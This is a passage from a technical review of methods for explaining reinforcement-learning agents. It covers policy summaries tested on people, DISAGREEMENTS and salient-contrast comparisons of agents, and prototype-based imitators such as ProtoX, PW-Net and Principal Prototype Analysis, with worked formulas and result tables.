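In simulation, each summary generally worked best for the viewer model used to select its examples, except in Pac-Man, where the reward-inferring model did about equally well with either summary. With matching summaries, reward inference recovered the policy more accurately than imitation in the grid but less accurately in the other two tasks.

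For the study with people, Lage and colleagues recruited 147 participants online and left out Pac-Man, which people already know. Each participant saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The researchers chose summaries and test states on which the two models behaved very differently. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Task | Viewer assumed in building the summary | Imitating model | Reward-inferring model | People |
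|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitating | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | Reward-inferring | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Coloured grid | Imitating | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Coloured grid | Reward-inferring | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Random guessing would score 25% in the HIV task and 20% in the grid. In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the summary for imitators. This fits their own accounts of how they made their predictions, in which 78% described matching new patients to similar ones and only one person described inferring a goal. This is unsurprising because working out a plan from rewards requires knowing what a drug will do to six unfamiliar measurements. The layout may also have contributed, because people given the summary for imitators saw separate states, while the other group saw short runs of consecutive states, which offer an imitator less variety.

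The grid results match neither model. People scored almost the same with both summaries. Their scores were far below those of either model when it was given the summary designed for it, and well above those of either model when it was given the other summary. When people described how they had reasoned, 27% described something like reward inference, such as an agent "always working towards a blue square", and 15% described imitation. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. People who described reward inference got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation, but they still did no better with the summary designed for reward inference than with the other one.

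People had trouble partly because they noticed other features. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile colour mattered. In the HIV task, some compared the shapes of the bar charts. *An Overview of Machine Teaching (2018)* raises the same difficulty for teaching between people and robots, which may view the world differently. A summary that suits the right kind of reasoning can still fail if the viewer uses the wrong features to judge similarity or infer rewards.

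### Showing where two agents part

Someone choosing between two self-driving cars needs to know how their driving differs, which is a narrower question than how each one drives. Few researchers have addressed it, and Saulières lists only two works on comparing policies. Separate summaries of two policies can easily miss the differences. Suppose a second corridor robot gives the charger slightly more weight and goes left only from cells 1 to 4. Examples from cells 3 and 8 would make the two robots look identical, although they act differently in cells 5 and 6.

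HIGHLIGHTS has this problem with any two competent agents, because they will probably rate the same states as important and act alike in them. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) presents DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm designed for comparing agents that searches directly for their differences. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. At every state, the algorithm also checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take. If the actions differ, the Disagreer plays on from that state for a fixed number of steps while the algorithm records where it goes. The algorithm then restores the game to the point of disagreement, and the Leader continues. After several games the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which states the two of them reach.

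This usually produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many of them are trivial. One car may overtake on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank a disagreement by where it leads:

importance = | V(s_L) − V(s_D) |, with V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s).

Here s_L and s_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach after the same number of steps, and V_L and V_D are each agent's estimates of a state's value. The algorithm first rescales each agent's estimates to run from 0 to 1. It then keeps the highest-ranked pairs of clips, five in the user studies, and leaves out pairs that overlap too much or begin or end in the same state.

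Summing the two agents' ratings gives more importance to disagreements in which both rate the same outcome higher. If they rate the Leader's end state 0.9 and 0.8 and the Disagreer's 0.3 and 0.4, the importance is 1.0. But if each agent rates its own end state 0.9 and the other's 0.4, both sums are 1.3 and the importance is zero. A cautious car and a fast one might disagree in this way. The measure is therefore better suited to finding the more capable agent than to showing a buyer a difference in driving style.

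The user studies are consistent with this. In the first, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger, with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. One group watched DISAGREEMENTS clips, and the other watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. The DISAGREEMENTS group identified the better agent significantly more often in all three pairings, including the close one between the two weaker agents. Several people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. The groups were equally confident in their answers. However, DISAGREEMENTS also shows both agents on the same screen, so its advantage may come from the presentation as well as the choice of states.

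In the second study, 45 people compared cars rewarded for different behaviors, such as keeping their distance from other vehicles or driving fast in the right-hand lane, and said which car showed a given trait more strongly. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one of the two comparisons (p = 0.014), but mostly because the other method's clips happened to show the distance-keeping car only in the right-hand lane. In the other comparison, DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question, though not significantly. Its clips happened to show a car with no traffic in its lane, which made the car look faster and less careful than it was. The participants had no clear preference between the methods.

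### Judging whether an update helped

The two agents are often an old and a new version of the same system. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied people who had corrected an agent and then had to decide whether to accept the updated version. The agent moved around a small board, where it gained points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and each step. In each of five rounds, participants watched it play and marked the actions they would have changed. The system then proposed the policy, from a ready-made set, that agreed with most of their corrections.

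The analysis included 280 people in four groups. The control group was only told that the agent had changed and had no say in the change. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, which Solomon and colleagues call *salient contrast*. The researchers then compared each participant's decision with the policies' average scores over 18 boards.

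By that standard, the salient-contrast group decided best, and the difference was largest for harmful updates. They made the right choice on 72.7% of these, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The corrected board is misleading because the system chose the new policy for agreeing with the corrections made there. The policy can fix the mistakes that the participant noticed and create others elsewhere. People who saw the corrected board were better at judging whether the agent had improved on that one board. They judged 89.8% of such improvements correctly, compared with 77.7% for the salient-contrast group.

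After the five rounds, the salient-contrast group's agents also scored higher on average (9.77) than those of the control group (8.11) and the random-board group (9.02). Participants' satisfaction with the demonstrations did not reflect this advantage. Overall ratings were about equal, and participants rated the familiar board highest on whether the demonstration showed how their feedback had changed the agent.

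Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they already knew the correct scoring rule. With that rule and 18 boards, a program could just report which policy was better. The method would be more useful where nobody can write down what people want, but it would then need another measure of difference, perhaps one like that in DISAGREEMENTS. The board with the largest difference can also mislead viewers about which policy is better. If an update scores one point lower on each of 17 boards and eight points higher on the last, it is worse on average, but salient contrast would show the last board.

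### Viewers who fit neither model

Neither comparison method models the viewer, so neither can fail because such a model is wrong. A summary of a single agent has no second policy to help pick out the revealing states, and the evidence on how people infer what the summary leaves out is mixed. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, collected written reasons from 25 people who were learning to predict robots on small grids. Fifteen mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, two mostly copied earlier demonstrations, and eight did neither, often just restating the task or saying they were confused. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted best, as in the coloured grid, although the other groups were very small. People who work harder at the task may simply be more likely to think about rewards.

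Narayan takes the result as support for modelling people as inferring rewards. That probably holds for tasks of that kind, with two or three features and moves whose effects are obvious. But in the HIV task, nearly everyone who gave a clear account was imitating. Lage and colleagues suspect that familiarity with a task matters, but they did not test this.

One precaution is to choose examples that work for several kinds of viewer, as cells 6 and 7 do in the corridor. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the examples selected by the physical gap between paths also taught viewers with other rules fairly well. Those examples also worked best with people. Including every strategy adds a few clips but protects against the worst error imitators make.

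A more ambitious remedy is to find out what the particular viewer believes. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization (2025)* argues that methods that pick key states ignore the user's existing beliefs, and proposes choosing demonstrations based on those beliefs. The viewer's beliefs also change during the lesson, and not always as planned. The examples selected in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2022)* improved people's answers about the later ideas in a lesson but worsened their answers about the early ones, perhaps because the lesson moved on too fast.

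Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, therefore test people during the teaching. In their example, a delivery robot takes a two-step detour around mud, which shows that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. It then drives through mud when a detour would take four extra steps, which puts an upper limit on the penalty. The viewer then has to predict the robot's path in a new setting. The program represents what the viewer might believe as many possible sets of reward weights, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities after every demonstration and answer. After a wrong answer, the program gives a correction, another demonstration aimed at the misunderstanding, and further tests.

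In a study of 204 people, the researchers compared this with a fixed series of demonstrations, keeping the median number of demonstrations and tests equal. They measured *regret*, which is how much less reward a person's predicted path would earn than the best path. Regret averaged 0.24 with the full teaching loop and 0.42 with the fixed series, and most of the gain came from the harder of two tasks. A third group, given tests and corrections but no extra demonstrations, averaged 0.29, which was not significantly different from either. People taught with the full loop did not rate their own understanding any higher, so self-ratings alone would not have revealed the difference.

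Even this program assumes that viewers infer the agent's rewards from the examples. It treats any wrong path as a sign that the viewer has misjudged the penalty for crossing mud, whatever the reason for the mistake. A viewer who had copied an unsuitable earlier example would get another lesson about mud, and might pass the next test by copying the example in that lesson.

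## Learning prototypes from an agent's recorded actions

Someone who has watched a policy summary still has to decide which example applies to a new state. ProtoX calculates this match by comparing the new state with a set of learned prototypes. It then picks the action that the similar prototypes support most strongly, so anyone can check how often its choice matches the agent's.

Ragodos and colleagues train ProtoX by *behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning. The network learns to predict each recorded action from the state in which the agent took it. Because this requires only recordings, it would suit an auditor who has a system's logs but no access to the system itself.

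In one example from Super Mario Bros., Mario stands in front of a pipe and the agent presses "right" and "jump" together. ProtoX relates this state to prototypes in which Mario meets a pipe or a hole, or prepares to hit a brick. Their combined support, or *evidence*, for "right and jump" is 27.8, more than for any other action.

### Making a pipe resemble a hole

Ragodos and colleagues call the likeness between a pipe and a hole *scenario similarity*. Two states have it when the agent takes the same action in both for similar reasons. ProtoX has to combine it with *visual similarity* so that people can see why two states match.

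Visual similarity comes from an encoder that Ragodos and colleagues train before anything else, on groups of four states:

- s, any recorded state;
- s⁺, a state close to s in time, where the agent took the same action;
- s⁻, a state close to s in time, where the agent took a different action;
- s⁻⁻, a state far from s in time.

The encoder f learns to make this loss small:

max( ‖f(s) − f(s⁺)‖² − ‖f(s) − f(s⁻)‖² + m₁, 0 ) + max( ‖f(s) − f(s⁺)‖² − ‖f(s⁻) − f(s⁻⁻)‖² + m₂, 0 ).

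The margins m₁ and m₂ set how large the differences must be. If m₁ is 3, the squared distance from s to s⁺ is 4 and the squared distance from s to s⁻ is 5, the first part of the loss is 2. Training adjusts the encoder until the squared distance from s to s⁻ is at least 3 more than the squared distance from s to s⁺. The second part similarly separates s⁻ from s⁻⁻. The encoder also has to keep enough information for a decoder to reconstruct the picture.

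Training needs no labels for which pictures look alike, because it treats pictures close together in time as similar and those far apart as different. This works better in some games than in others. Mario moves steadily through a level, so moments far apart usually look different, but in Pong the ball can return to almost the same place many rallies later. The loss would then push apart states that a viewer would call identical.

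Once trained, the encoder stays fixed, and a linear layer A adapts its output to the agent's choices. A penalty, ‖AᵀA − I‖², keeps A close to an *isometry*, a transformation that leaves all distances unchanged. Without the penalty, A could rearrange the states freely and undo what the encoder learned. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, with a pipe at (4, 3) and a hole at (0, 3). If A halves only the first number, the distance between them falls from 4 to 2, and the penalty is (0.25 − 1)² ≈ 0.56. An exact isometry would keep the distance at 4, so ProtoX can represent scenario similarity only to the extent that it distorts visual similarity.

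Ragodos and colleagues show the effect by overlaying the 30 states closest to one in which Mario jumps over a hole. Before the linear layer, all 30 show Mario jumping over a hole, but after it, some show him jumping over a green pipe. The layer brings the two scenes together because the agent jumped in both. The recordings contain only the agent's actions, so the viewer has to judge whether it jumped for a similar reason.

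### From similarities to an action

ProtoX learns several prototypes for each action, so that one can stand for jumping over pipes and another for jumping over holes. It turns the distance d between a state and a prototype into a similarity:

similarity = exp(−βd), with β = 0.05.

This equals 1 at a distance of zero and falls slowly, to 0.61 at a distance of 10 and 0.37 at 20. The evidence for an action a is then a weighted sum over all the prototypes, including those learned for other actions:

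evidence(a) = Σⱼ wⱼ(a) · exp(−βdⱼ).

The weight wⱼ(a) states how strongly prototype j counts for or against action a. With three prototypes and two actions, the calculation might look like this:

| Prototype | Distance | Similarity | Weight for "jump" | Weight for "run" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe ahead | 5 | 0.78 | 20 | −5 |
| Hole ahead | 20 | 0.37 | 20 | −5 |
| Open ground | 40 | 0.14 | −5 | 20 |

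The evidence is 22.3 for jumping and −3.0 for running, so ProtoX predicts a jump. The pipe prototype contributes 15.6 to the evidence for jumping, and the hole prototype contributes 7.4. Someone who sees only the most similar prototype misses about a third of the support for the action.

### Five terms in one loss

Ragodos and colleagues train the prototypes, the linear layer and the weights together. The loss is the sum of five terms, and adjustable multipliers scale the last four.

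| Term | What it measures | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | How little probability ProtoX gives to the agent's recorded action | Predicting the agent's actions |
| Clustering | Average distance from each state to the nearest prototype for the agent's action there | A similar prototype for every state |
| Separation | The same distance to the nearest prototype for any other action, with a minus sign | Distance from prototypes for the wrong actions |
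| Representability | Squared distance from each prototype to the nearest real state, added up over the prototypes | Prototypes that resemble something in the recordings |
| Isometry | ‖AᵀA − I‖² | Keeping the encoder's visual similarity |

Clustering, which requires every state to have a prototype nearby, is easy to confuse with representability, which requires every prototype to be near a real state. If all the prototypes matched the same real state, representability would be perfect, but most states would have no prototype nearby. Clustering would be perfect if every state had a prototype near it, even if fifty spare prototypes lay in empty regions, where there would be no real state to show for them.

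Every 25 passes through the training data, ProtoX applies prototype projection, which moves each learned vector to the nearest real state's embedding, and then continues training. The representability term keeps these moves small so that projection does not severely degrade the predictions. Unlike ProtoPNet, ProtoX searches all recorded states, not just those with the prototype's own action. A prototype for "jump" could therefore land on a state where the agent ran, although the clustering and separation terms make this unlikely.

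Projection often moves several prototypes to the same state. ProtoX merges these duplicates after training and adds up their weights, which leaves the predictions unchanged. If two copies of a pipe prototype have weights of 12 and 8 for jumping, one copy with a weight of 20 gives the same evidence. For Mario level 1-1, merging reduced 350 prototypes to 17. The final counts were 12 for Mario level 8-3, 33 for Pong and 42 for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and surfaces for air.

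### How much there is to read

A person can look through all seventeen pictures, but a single picture rarely shows what its prototype represents. Ragodos and colleagues therefore overlay the 60 states most similar to each prototype to see what they have in common. One Seaquest prototype, for the action "fire", represents enemies to the right of the submarine. Another, for "up", shows the submarine with rescued divers and no enemies in front of it, when it can safely surface. Readers need some knowledge of the game to interpret these prototypes. A few others make little sense even with that knowledge, because the submarine sometimes fires at enemies that are not yet on the screen.

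ProtoX's prototypes are also whole states. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) explains that ProtoPNet can map where in a picture each of its patches matches. To get something similar from ProtoX, Ragodos and colleagues cover patches of the prototype one at a time and measure how much its similarity to the current state changes.

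Merging removes only exact duplicates, so two prototypes from neighbouring frames can look the same to a person and still count separately. Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that some redundancy remains. Readers also have a weight to interpret for each pairing of prototype and action, which makes 119 weights for 17 prototypes and seven possible actions. Ragodos and colleagues did not test the explanations with human participants, so their claim that the explanations are easy to follow rests on the number of prototypes and a few worked examples.

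### Agreement in four games

For each game, Ragodos and colleagues trained ProtoX on 30,000 state-action pairs from a nearly perfect agent and tested it on another 10,000. They compared it with three other imitators. The first is an ordinary image network without prototypes, trained on the same recordings. The second, VIPER, builds a decision tree, which picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as the ball's position. The third, GAIfO, is a neural network that learns partly by practising in the game.

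In each table cell, the number before the slash is the action agreement over all test states. The number after it is the agreement at *flip points*, states where the agent's action differs from its previous one.

| Game | ProtoX | Network without prototypes | VIPER | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% / 84% | 95% / 80% | 45% / 44% | 19% / 22% |
| Seaquest | 96% / 87% | 98% / 99% | 31% / 24% | 11% / 6% |
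| Mario 1-1 | 93% / 94% | 99% / 97% | – | 33% / 18% |
| Mario 8-3 | 95% / 89% | 99% / 99% | – | 25% / 16% |

The network without prototypes is the most informative comparison because it shows how much the prototypes reduce agreement with the agent. The average reduction is three percentage points, which Ragodos and colleagues call small, but it looks larger as a count of errors. In Mario 1-1, ProtoX's prediction differs from the agent's action in 7% of states, compared with 1% for the ordinary network. In about 6% of states, then, ProtoX explains an action the agent did not take, even though the recordings contained enough information to predict the right one.

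These figures come from a single training run per game, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The test states also come from the same agent playing the same game. A Mario level's layout never changes, so a good agent may pass through nearly the same states each time it plays. High agreement on those states doesn't show that ProtoX would predict the agent's actions in unfamiliar situations.

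### Why the decision tree did so badly

VIPER's 45% in Pong is surprising given its earlier record. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced the method and produced a 769-node tree that won every point in Pong, as did the network it copied. The tree did this using extracted features, while the network played from images, so the difference in input cannot by itself explain the low score in the later comparison.

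This may be because the two papers measure different things. Bastani and colleagues measure reward, and they train the tree mostly on states with a large gap between the best and worst action values, the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick clips. When the gap is small, the tree can disagree with the agent without losing much reward. Ragodos and colleagues count every disagreement equally. They limited the tree to ten levels but found that more levels raised agreement by less than three points, so the tree's size was probably not the main problem.

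GAIfO is a weak baseline for another reason. Ragodos and colleagues cite evidence that methods of its type do poorly in Atari games when they learn from images. A method that looks up the most similar recorded states and copies their actions would have been a more demanding comparison. They mention one such method, VINN, but did not test it. That comparison could have shown whether a few dozen prototypes predict actions as well as a search through all 30,000 recorded states.

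### What happens when the action changes

A program can have high overall agreement with an agent and still miss every change in the agent's actions. For example, if the agent changes its action in 10% of steps, a program that repeats the agent's last action agrees with it 90% of the time. An explanation built on such a program would be useless at those changes, where people most want one.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who waits at a red light for many steps and accelerates when it turns green. A model that always copies the previous action gets only one step of this recording wrong, the one where the driver starts to accelerate. If the model drives the car itself, it keeps repeating its own last action and never moves.

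This *copycat problem* can occur even if nobody gives the imitator the previous action, because a network can often infer it from the last few frames, which ProtoX also receives. Training may even favour copying. For example, if an imitator that reacts to the traffic light gets 5% of the recorded actions wrong, but the driver changes action in only 3% of steps, copying the previous action produces fewer errors. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) stresses that this is not overfitting, because a copier also does well on recordings it has not seen and fails only when it has to act.

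ProtoX scores 84% to 94% at flip points, so it does much more than copy the previous action, which would score zero there. Its encoder training may help, because s and s⁻ are close in time but belong to different actions. Flips also make for clear explanations. In one pair of consecutive Mario frames, the best match changes from a prototype of running on open ground to one of jumping over a pipe, which suggests that the pipe is the relevant difference.

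The prototypes do not seem to explain the high scores. The ordinary network did better at flip points in every game except Pong, out of four. In Seaquest, ProtoX missed 13% of these points and the ordinary network missed 1%. The sample size is also unclear. Ragodos and colleagues report 10,000 flip points from a test set of only 10,000 states, which cannot all be flip points if the agent ever repeats an action.

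A flip point is a rather crude marker of an important moment. An agent that steadily alternates between "left" and "right" produces one at every step, although nothing new is happening. Wen and colleagues instead train a small network to predict each action from the previous actions alone, and find the steps where it fails. This method would pick out the green light but not the steady alternation. They give the steps the network fails to predict more weight when training imitators, which improved the imitators' performance in simulated driving and robot tasks. ProtoX's loss has no such weighting, and adding it might reduce the errors at flip points.

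### If the imitator had to act

Ragodos and colleagues test ProtoX only on states that the original agent reached, which suits their aim of explaining the agent rather than replacing it. The scores would be a less reliable guide if someone used ProtoX to simulate the agent over a whole run. If ProtoX agreed with the agent 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would more likely than not choose a different action at least once within 14 steps. Each different action can lead to a state unlike any in the recordings, where further errors are more likely.

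How much a policy's disagreements with the agent reduce its reward depends on where they occur. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which the agent walks left and turns off at the last moment to collect the largest prize. A policy that always goes left agrees with the agent everywhere except at the turning but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but collects a prize nearly as large. The first policy therefore scores far higher on action agreement even though it earns less.

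VIPER deals with both difficulties. It runs the tree in the game, records the states that the tree's mistakes lead to, and labels them with the actions the original agent would have taken. It also weights states by importance, which makes the tree most accurate where errors matter most. With this weighting, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for a perfect score in Pong, compared with 7,967 without it. But VIPER requires access to the game, the agent and some measure of the agent's action values, and ProtoX is designed for cases where none of these is available.

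### Later work

Since 2022, researchers have mostly moved away from learning prototypes together with an imitator. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023), as in PW-Net, people choose the prototypical states and the network learns only how to compare new states with them. *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024) describes another line of research, which uses prototypes to help agents ignore visual distractions.

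Vamshi and Yang return to automatic selection, but they choose the prototypes before training the part of the network that acts. They argue that learning both at once harms performance, citing a variant of PW-Net that learns its prototypes with clustering and separation terms, much as ProtoX does. Its average reward was −10 in a car-racing game, compared with 220 for the original agent, and 8.6 in Pong, compared with 12.1. However, choosing prototypes in advance does not prevent poor performance if they are chosen badly. Fixed prototypes taken from the centres of clusters scored −19.5 in Pong, worse than the variant, and did hardly better than it in the racing game.

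Vamshi and Yang also varied the number of prototypes. For a simulated walking robot, reward rose with more prototypes and then levelled off. In Pong, reward rose and then fell, which they attribute to noise in the image embeddings. Adding prototypes may therefore lengthen an explanation without improving the network. They did not rerun ProtoX, so their results cast doubt on how it learns prototypes but do not confirm or overturn the agreement scores from 2022.

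*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), which identified the copycat problem, had little success with images, and *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still treats the problem as a significant challenge for imitation learning. In the 2025 paper's benchmark for driving programs, the imitator's own actions determine what happens next. ProtoX has not yet been tested this way.

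## Making an agent choose actions by comparison with prototypes

Unlike ProtoX, PW-Net, the wrapper from *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, plays the game itself. It keeps all of the original agent's network except the last layer, which turns an embedding into an action. In place of that layer, it chooses actions by comparing the current state with a few prototypes. In the racing game, these prototypes show a left turn, a right turn, accelerating and braking. In an example from the guide to the code, Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, the state most resembles the prototypes for turning left and accelerating, so the car does both.

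### From a state to an action

PW-Net calculates an action in four steps:

1. The original agent's encoder f turns the state s into an embedding, z = f(s).
2. Each prototype has its own small *transformation network* h, which turns z into a new vector h(z). The same network processes the embedding of the prototype's state and produces the prototype vector p.
3. The wrapper takes the squared distance d² between h(z) and p and converts it into a similarity with ProtoPNet's formula, log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ).
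4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each action.

The constant ε determines the score of a perfect match. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, which applies PW-Net to a solar plant with a battery and a hydrogen store, sets it to 0.00001. With that value and natural logarithms, the similarities are:

| Squared distance d² | Similarity |
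|---|---|
| 0 | 11.513 |
| 0.1 | 2.398 |
| 1 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.095 |

The battery has two prototypes. One shows cheap electricity, plenty of sun and an empty battery, which is an obvious time to charge. The other shows expensive electricity, little sun and a full battery, which is an obvious time to sell. The first has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, so the battery's power is the current hour's similarity to the first minus its similarity to the second. If the hour has a squared distance of 0.1 from the charging prototype and 1 from the selling prototype, the power is 2.398 − 0.693 = 1.705, and the battery charges. If the distances are swapped, it discharges at the same rate.

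When a state is far from both prototypes, the two similarities and their difference are close to zero, so the battery does almost nothing. A person can see from the low scores that neither prototype fits, but the wrapper still uses those scores to choose an action.

### What people set and what training changes

People choose the prototypical states and the weights before training, and the encoder stays the same as in the original agent. Training changes only the transformation networks, using states recorded from the original agent to reduce the difference between the wrapper's actions and the agent's. This is behavioural cloning, as in ProtoX, except that the wrapper uses the agent's own encoder.

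A prototype's vector changes whenever its transformation network changes, but the state it is computed from stays the same. The energy-storage paper recalculates the vectors throughout training and stores them only at the end. Each prototype vector in PW-Net always comes from the state that people see, so PW-Net doesn't need prototype projection.

The team says it set the weights by hand because learned weights could tie one prototype to several undesirable actions. With fixed weights, the left-turn picture counts only towards turning left. If it also had a weight for braking, a reader would have to remember both effects.

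### Similarity can end up restating the action

The training objective measures only how well the wrapper copies the agent's actions, so states that look alike to a person may not end up close together.

Suppose the original agent's steering is a number from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), which its last layer computes as a weighted sum of the embedding. A transformation network could learn to output twice that sum and nothing else. The distance between two states would then be twice the difference between their steering values.

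For example, an agent might have one prototype where it steers fully right and another where it steers fully left. In a state where the agent steers at 0.5, the distances to these prototypes are 1 and 3, the similarities are 0.693 and 0.105, and the difference between the similarities is 0.588. The tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, turns this difference into a steering value of 0.53. Original values of 0.25 and 0.75 become 0.22 and 0.91.

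This wrapper would steer much like the original agent. But saying that a state resembles the right-turn prototype would mean only that the agent steers right in that state. Any other state where the agent steers fully right would work equally well as the prototype, even one where the car is spinning on the grass.

The example shows what the training objective allows, but trained PW-Nets may be less extreme. A milder form of the problem occurs in image classifiers. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, 2023) describes a "semantic gap" in prototype-based methods between similarity inside the network and similarity in the images.

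### A pool of prototypes that actions share

It is hard to pick a typical state for each of the 17 controls of a simulated human body, though a good picture of a left turn is easy to pick. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) uses a related wrapper that explains actions through concepts instead of example states. Other methods keep the prototypes but choose them automatically.

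Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, do this with Shared-PW-Net. It has a single transformation network and a pool of learned prototype vectors. Each action has a few slots, and each slot has a set of probabilities for choosing among the prototypes in the pool. Early in training, a slot can blend several prototypes. A setting called the temperature then falls from 1 to 0.001 over 30 passes through the data, which forces each slot to settle on one. For example, if a slot's scores for two prototypes are 2 and 1, the probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but more than 99.99% and less than 0.01% at a temperature of 0.1. (The actual method also adds random noise to the scores.)

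A penalty discourages two slots of the same action from using the same prototype, but slots of different actions can share one. In a Car Racing model with six prototypes and three slots per action, two pictures of right turns were used for both steering and braking, and a picture of a left turn was used for both steering and accelerating. This sharing shows the reader that the model links some bends with braking and others with accelerating, which one picture per action would hide. However, Shared-PW-Net learns its final weights, so the reader also needs them to see how strongly and in which direction each picture affects the steering.

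For each action, Borzillo and colleagues collect the states where the original agent takes it and divide them into as many clusters as the action has slots in the prototype pool. They use the cluster centres as the initial prototypes. In Car Racing, where the car can steer and brake at the same time, they assign a state to each control that the agent uses more strongly than average.

Initializing the prototypes from clusters raised the reward in all four Car Racing set-ups, but usually only slightly. The reward rose from 211.48 to 219.20 with four prototypes, and from 219.05 to 219.35 with six prototypes and two slots per action. In Pong, it raised the reward in two set-ups and lowered it in the other two.

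### One representative for each kind of action

In Principal Prototype Analysis, Vamshi and Yang record the original agent's embeddings and actions and sort the embeddings into classes by action. They then learn one representative vector per class, find the recorded state closest to each, and give these states to an ordinary PW-Net in place of states picked by a person.

The representatives come from a one-layer network g, which reduces each embedding to 50 numbers. Vamshi and Yang train it with the sum of two losses. The first pulls states towards the representative of their own class and pushes them away from the others:

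L₁ = mean over classes of log( 1 + Σ_same exp( α(D − m) ) ) + mean over classes of log( 1 + Σ_other exp( −α(D − m) ) ).

D is the distance ‖g(z) − θ‖ between a state and a class's representative θ, and m is a margin. The first sum covers the states that belong to the class and is large when any of them lies far from θ. The second covers all other states and is large when any of them lies close to θ. The factor α makes the worst-placed states count most. With α = 10, a state that is 0.5 further from θ than another state in the class contributes about 148 times as much to the first sum.

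These signs follow Vamshi and Yang's description of the loss. Their printed formula has both signs reversed, which would push states away from their own representative. They adapted the loss from a version that uses cosine similarity, where a higher number means closer, so they may have forgotten to flip the signs when they switched to distance.

The second loss tries to preserve the arrangement of the embeddings. Vamshi and Yang assume that embeddings lie near a curved surface, which small flat patches can approximate. To build a patch, they start from a state and its nearest neighbours and keep adding neighbours as long as a flat three-dimensional patch still fits all of them well. For any two states, they measure the distance o from one state to the other's patch and the distance p along that patch. The similarity is

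s = 1 / (1 + o²)^A × 1 / (1 + p)^B,

averaged over both directions, and the loss is

L₂ = Σ ( δ(1 − s) − ‖g(zᵢ) − g(zⱼ)‖ )², summed over pairs of states.

Training therefore pushes each pair toward a distance of δ(1 − s). Vamshi and Yang set δ to 2 and used A = 4 and B = 0.5 as reference values in their tests. With these values, two states one unit apart along a patch have a similarity of 0.71 and a target distance of 0.59. If they are one unit apart in a direction straight off the patch, the similarity is 0.06 and the target distance is 1.88. The first pair might be two moments in the same bend at slightly different speeds, while the second might be unrelated situations that the encoder happened to place close together.

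The losses can conflict. A state just before the braking point and one just after it may lie on the same patch but belong to different action classes. The first loss then separates them while the second keeps them close together. The representative of "brake" is therefore likely to come from well inside the class, so it does not show readers where braking begins.

### What a single representative leaves out

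If the car steers left both in bends and when overtaking, a single "steer left" picture can show only one of these situations. ProtoX, Shared-PW-Net and an ordinary PW-Net can all keep a prototype for each.

Sorting states by their strongest control also loses combinations of controls. A state in which the car brakes at 0.6 and steers left at 0.5 counts as a braking state. Braking while turning into a corner has no class of its own, though a driver would consider it normal.

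Vamshi and Yang sort by the size of each control signal and ignore its sign. This does little harm in Car Racing, because they treat left and right as separate classes. But in BipedalWalker, where a robot walks on two legs, hard forward and hard backward pushes by the same joint fall into one class. The class's representative shows only one of these movements, so a viewer can't tell from it when the joint moves the other way.

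The missing sign also makes it unclear how the wrapper pushes a joint in both directions. The similarity formula never gives a negative number, so one prototype with one fixed weight can push a joint in only one direction. That is why the battery needed two prototypes. A robot whose joints push only one way could hardly walk, yet Vamshi and Yang's wrapper scored 312.10 in BipedalWalker, compared with 312.32 for the original agent. The wrapper must therefore have some way to push joints in both directions, perhaps through weights that let one joint's prototype affect another joint. Vamshi and Yang do not describe how this works, although a reader would need to know it to follow the robot's decisions.

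### The rewards side by side

The table below gives average episode rewards from the two papers. PW-Net\* and PW-Net\*\* are versions of PW-Net that learn their prototypes. In Borzillo and colleagues' experiments, PW-Net\* projects its prototypes once, after training, and PW-Net\*\* projects them repeatedly during training.

| Agent | Car Racing (Borzillo and colleagues) | Car Racing (Vamshi and Yang) | Pong (Borzillo and colleagues) | Pong (Vamshi and Yang) |
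|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 218.41 | 219.56 | 11.94 | 12.07 |
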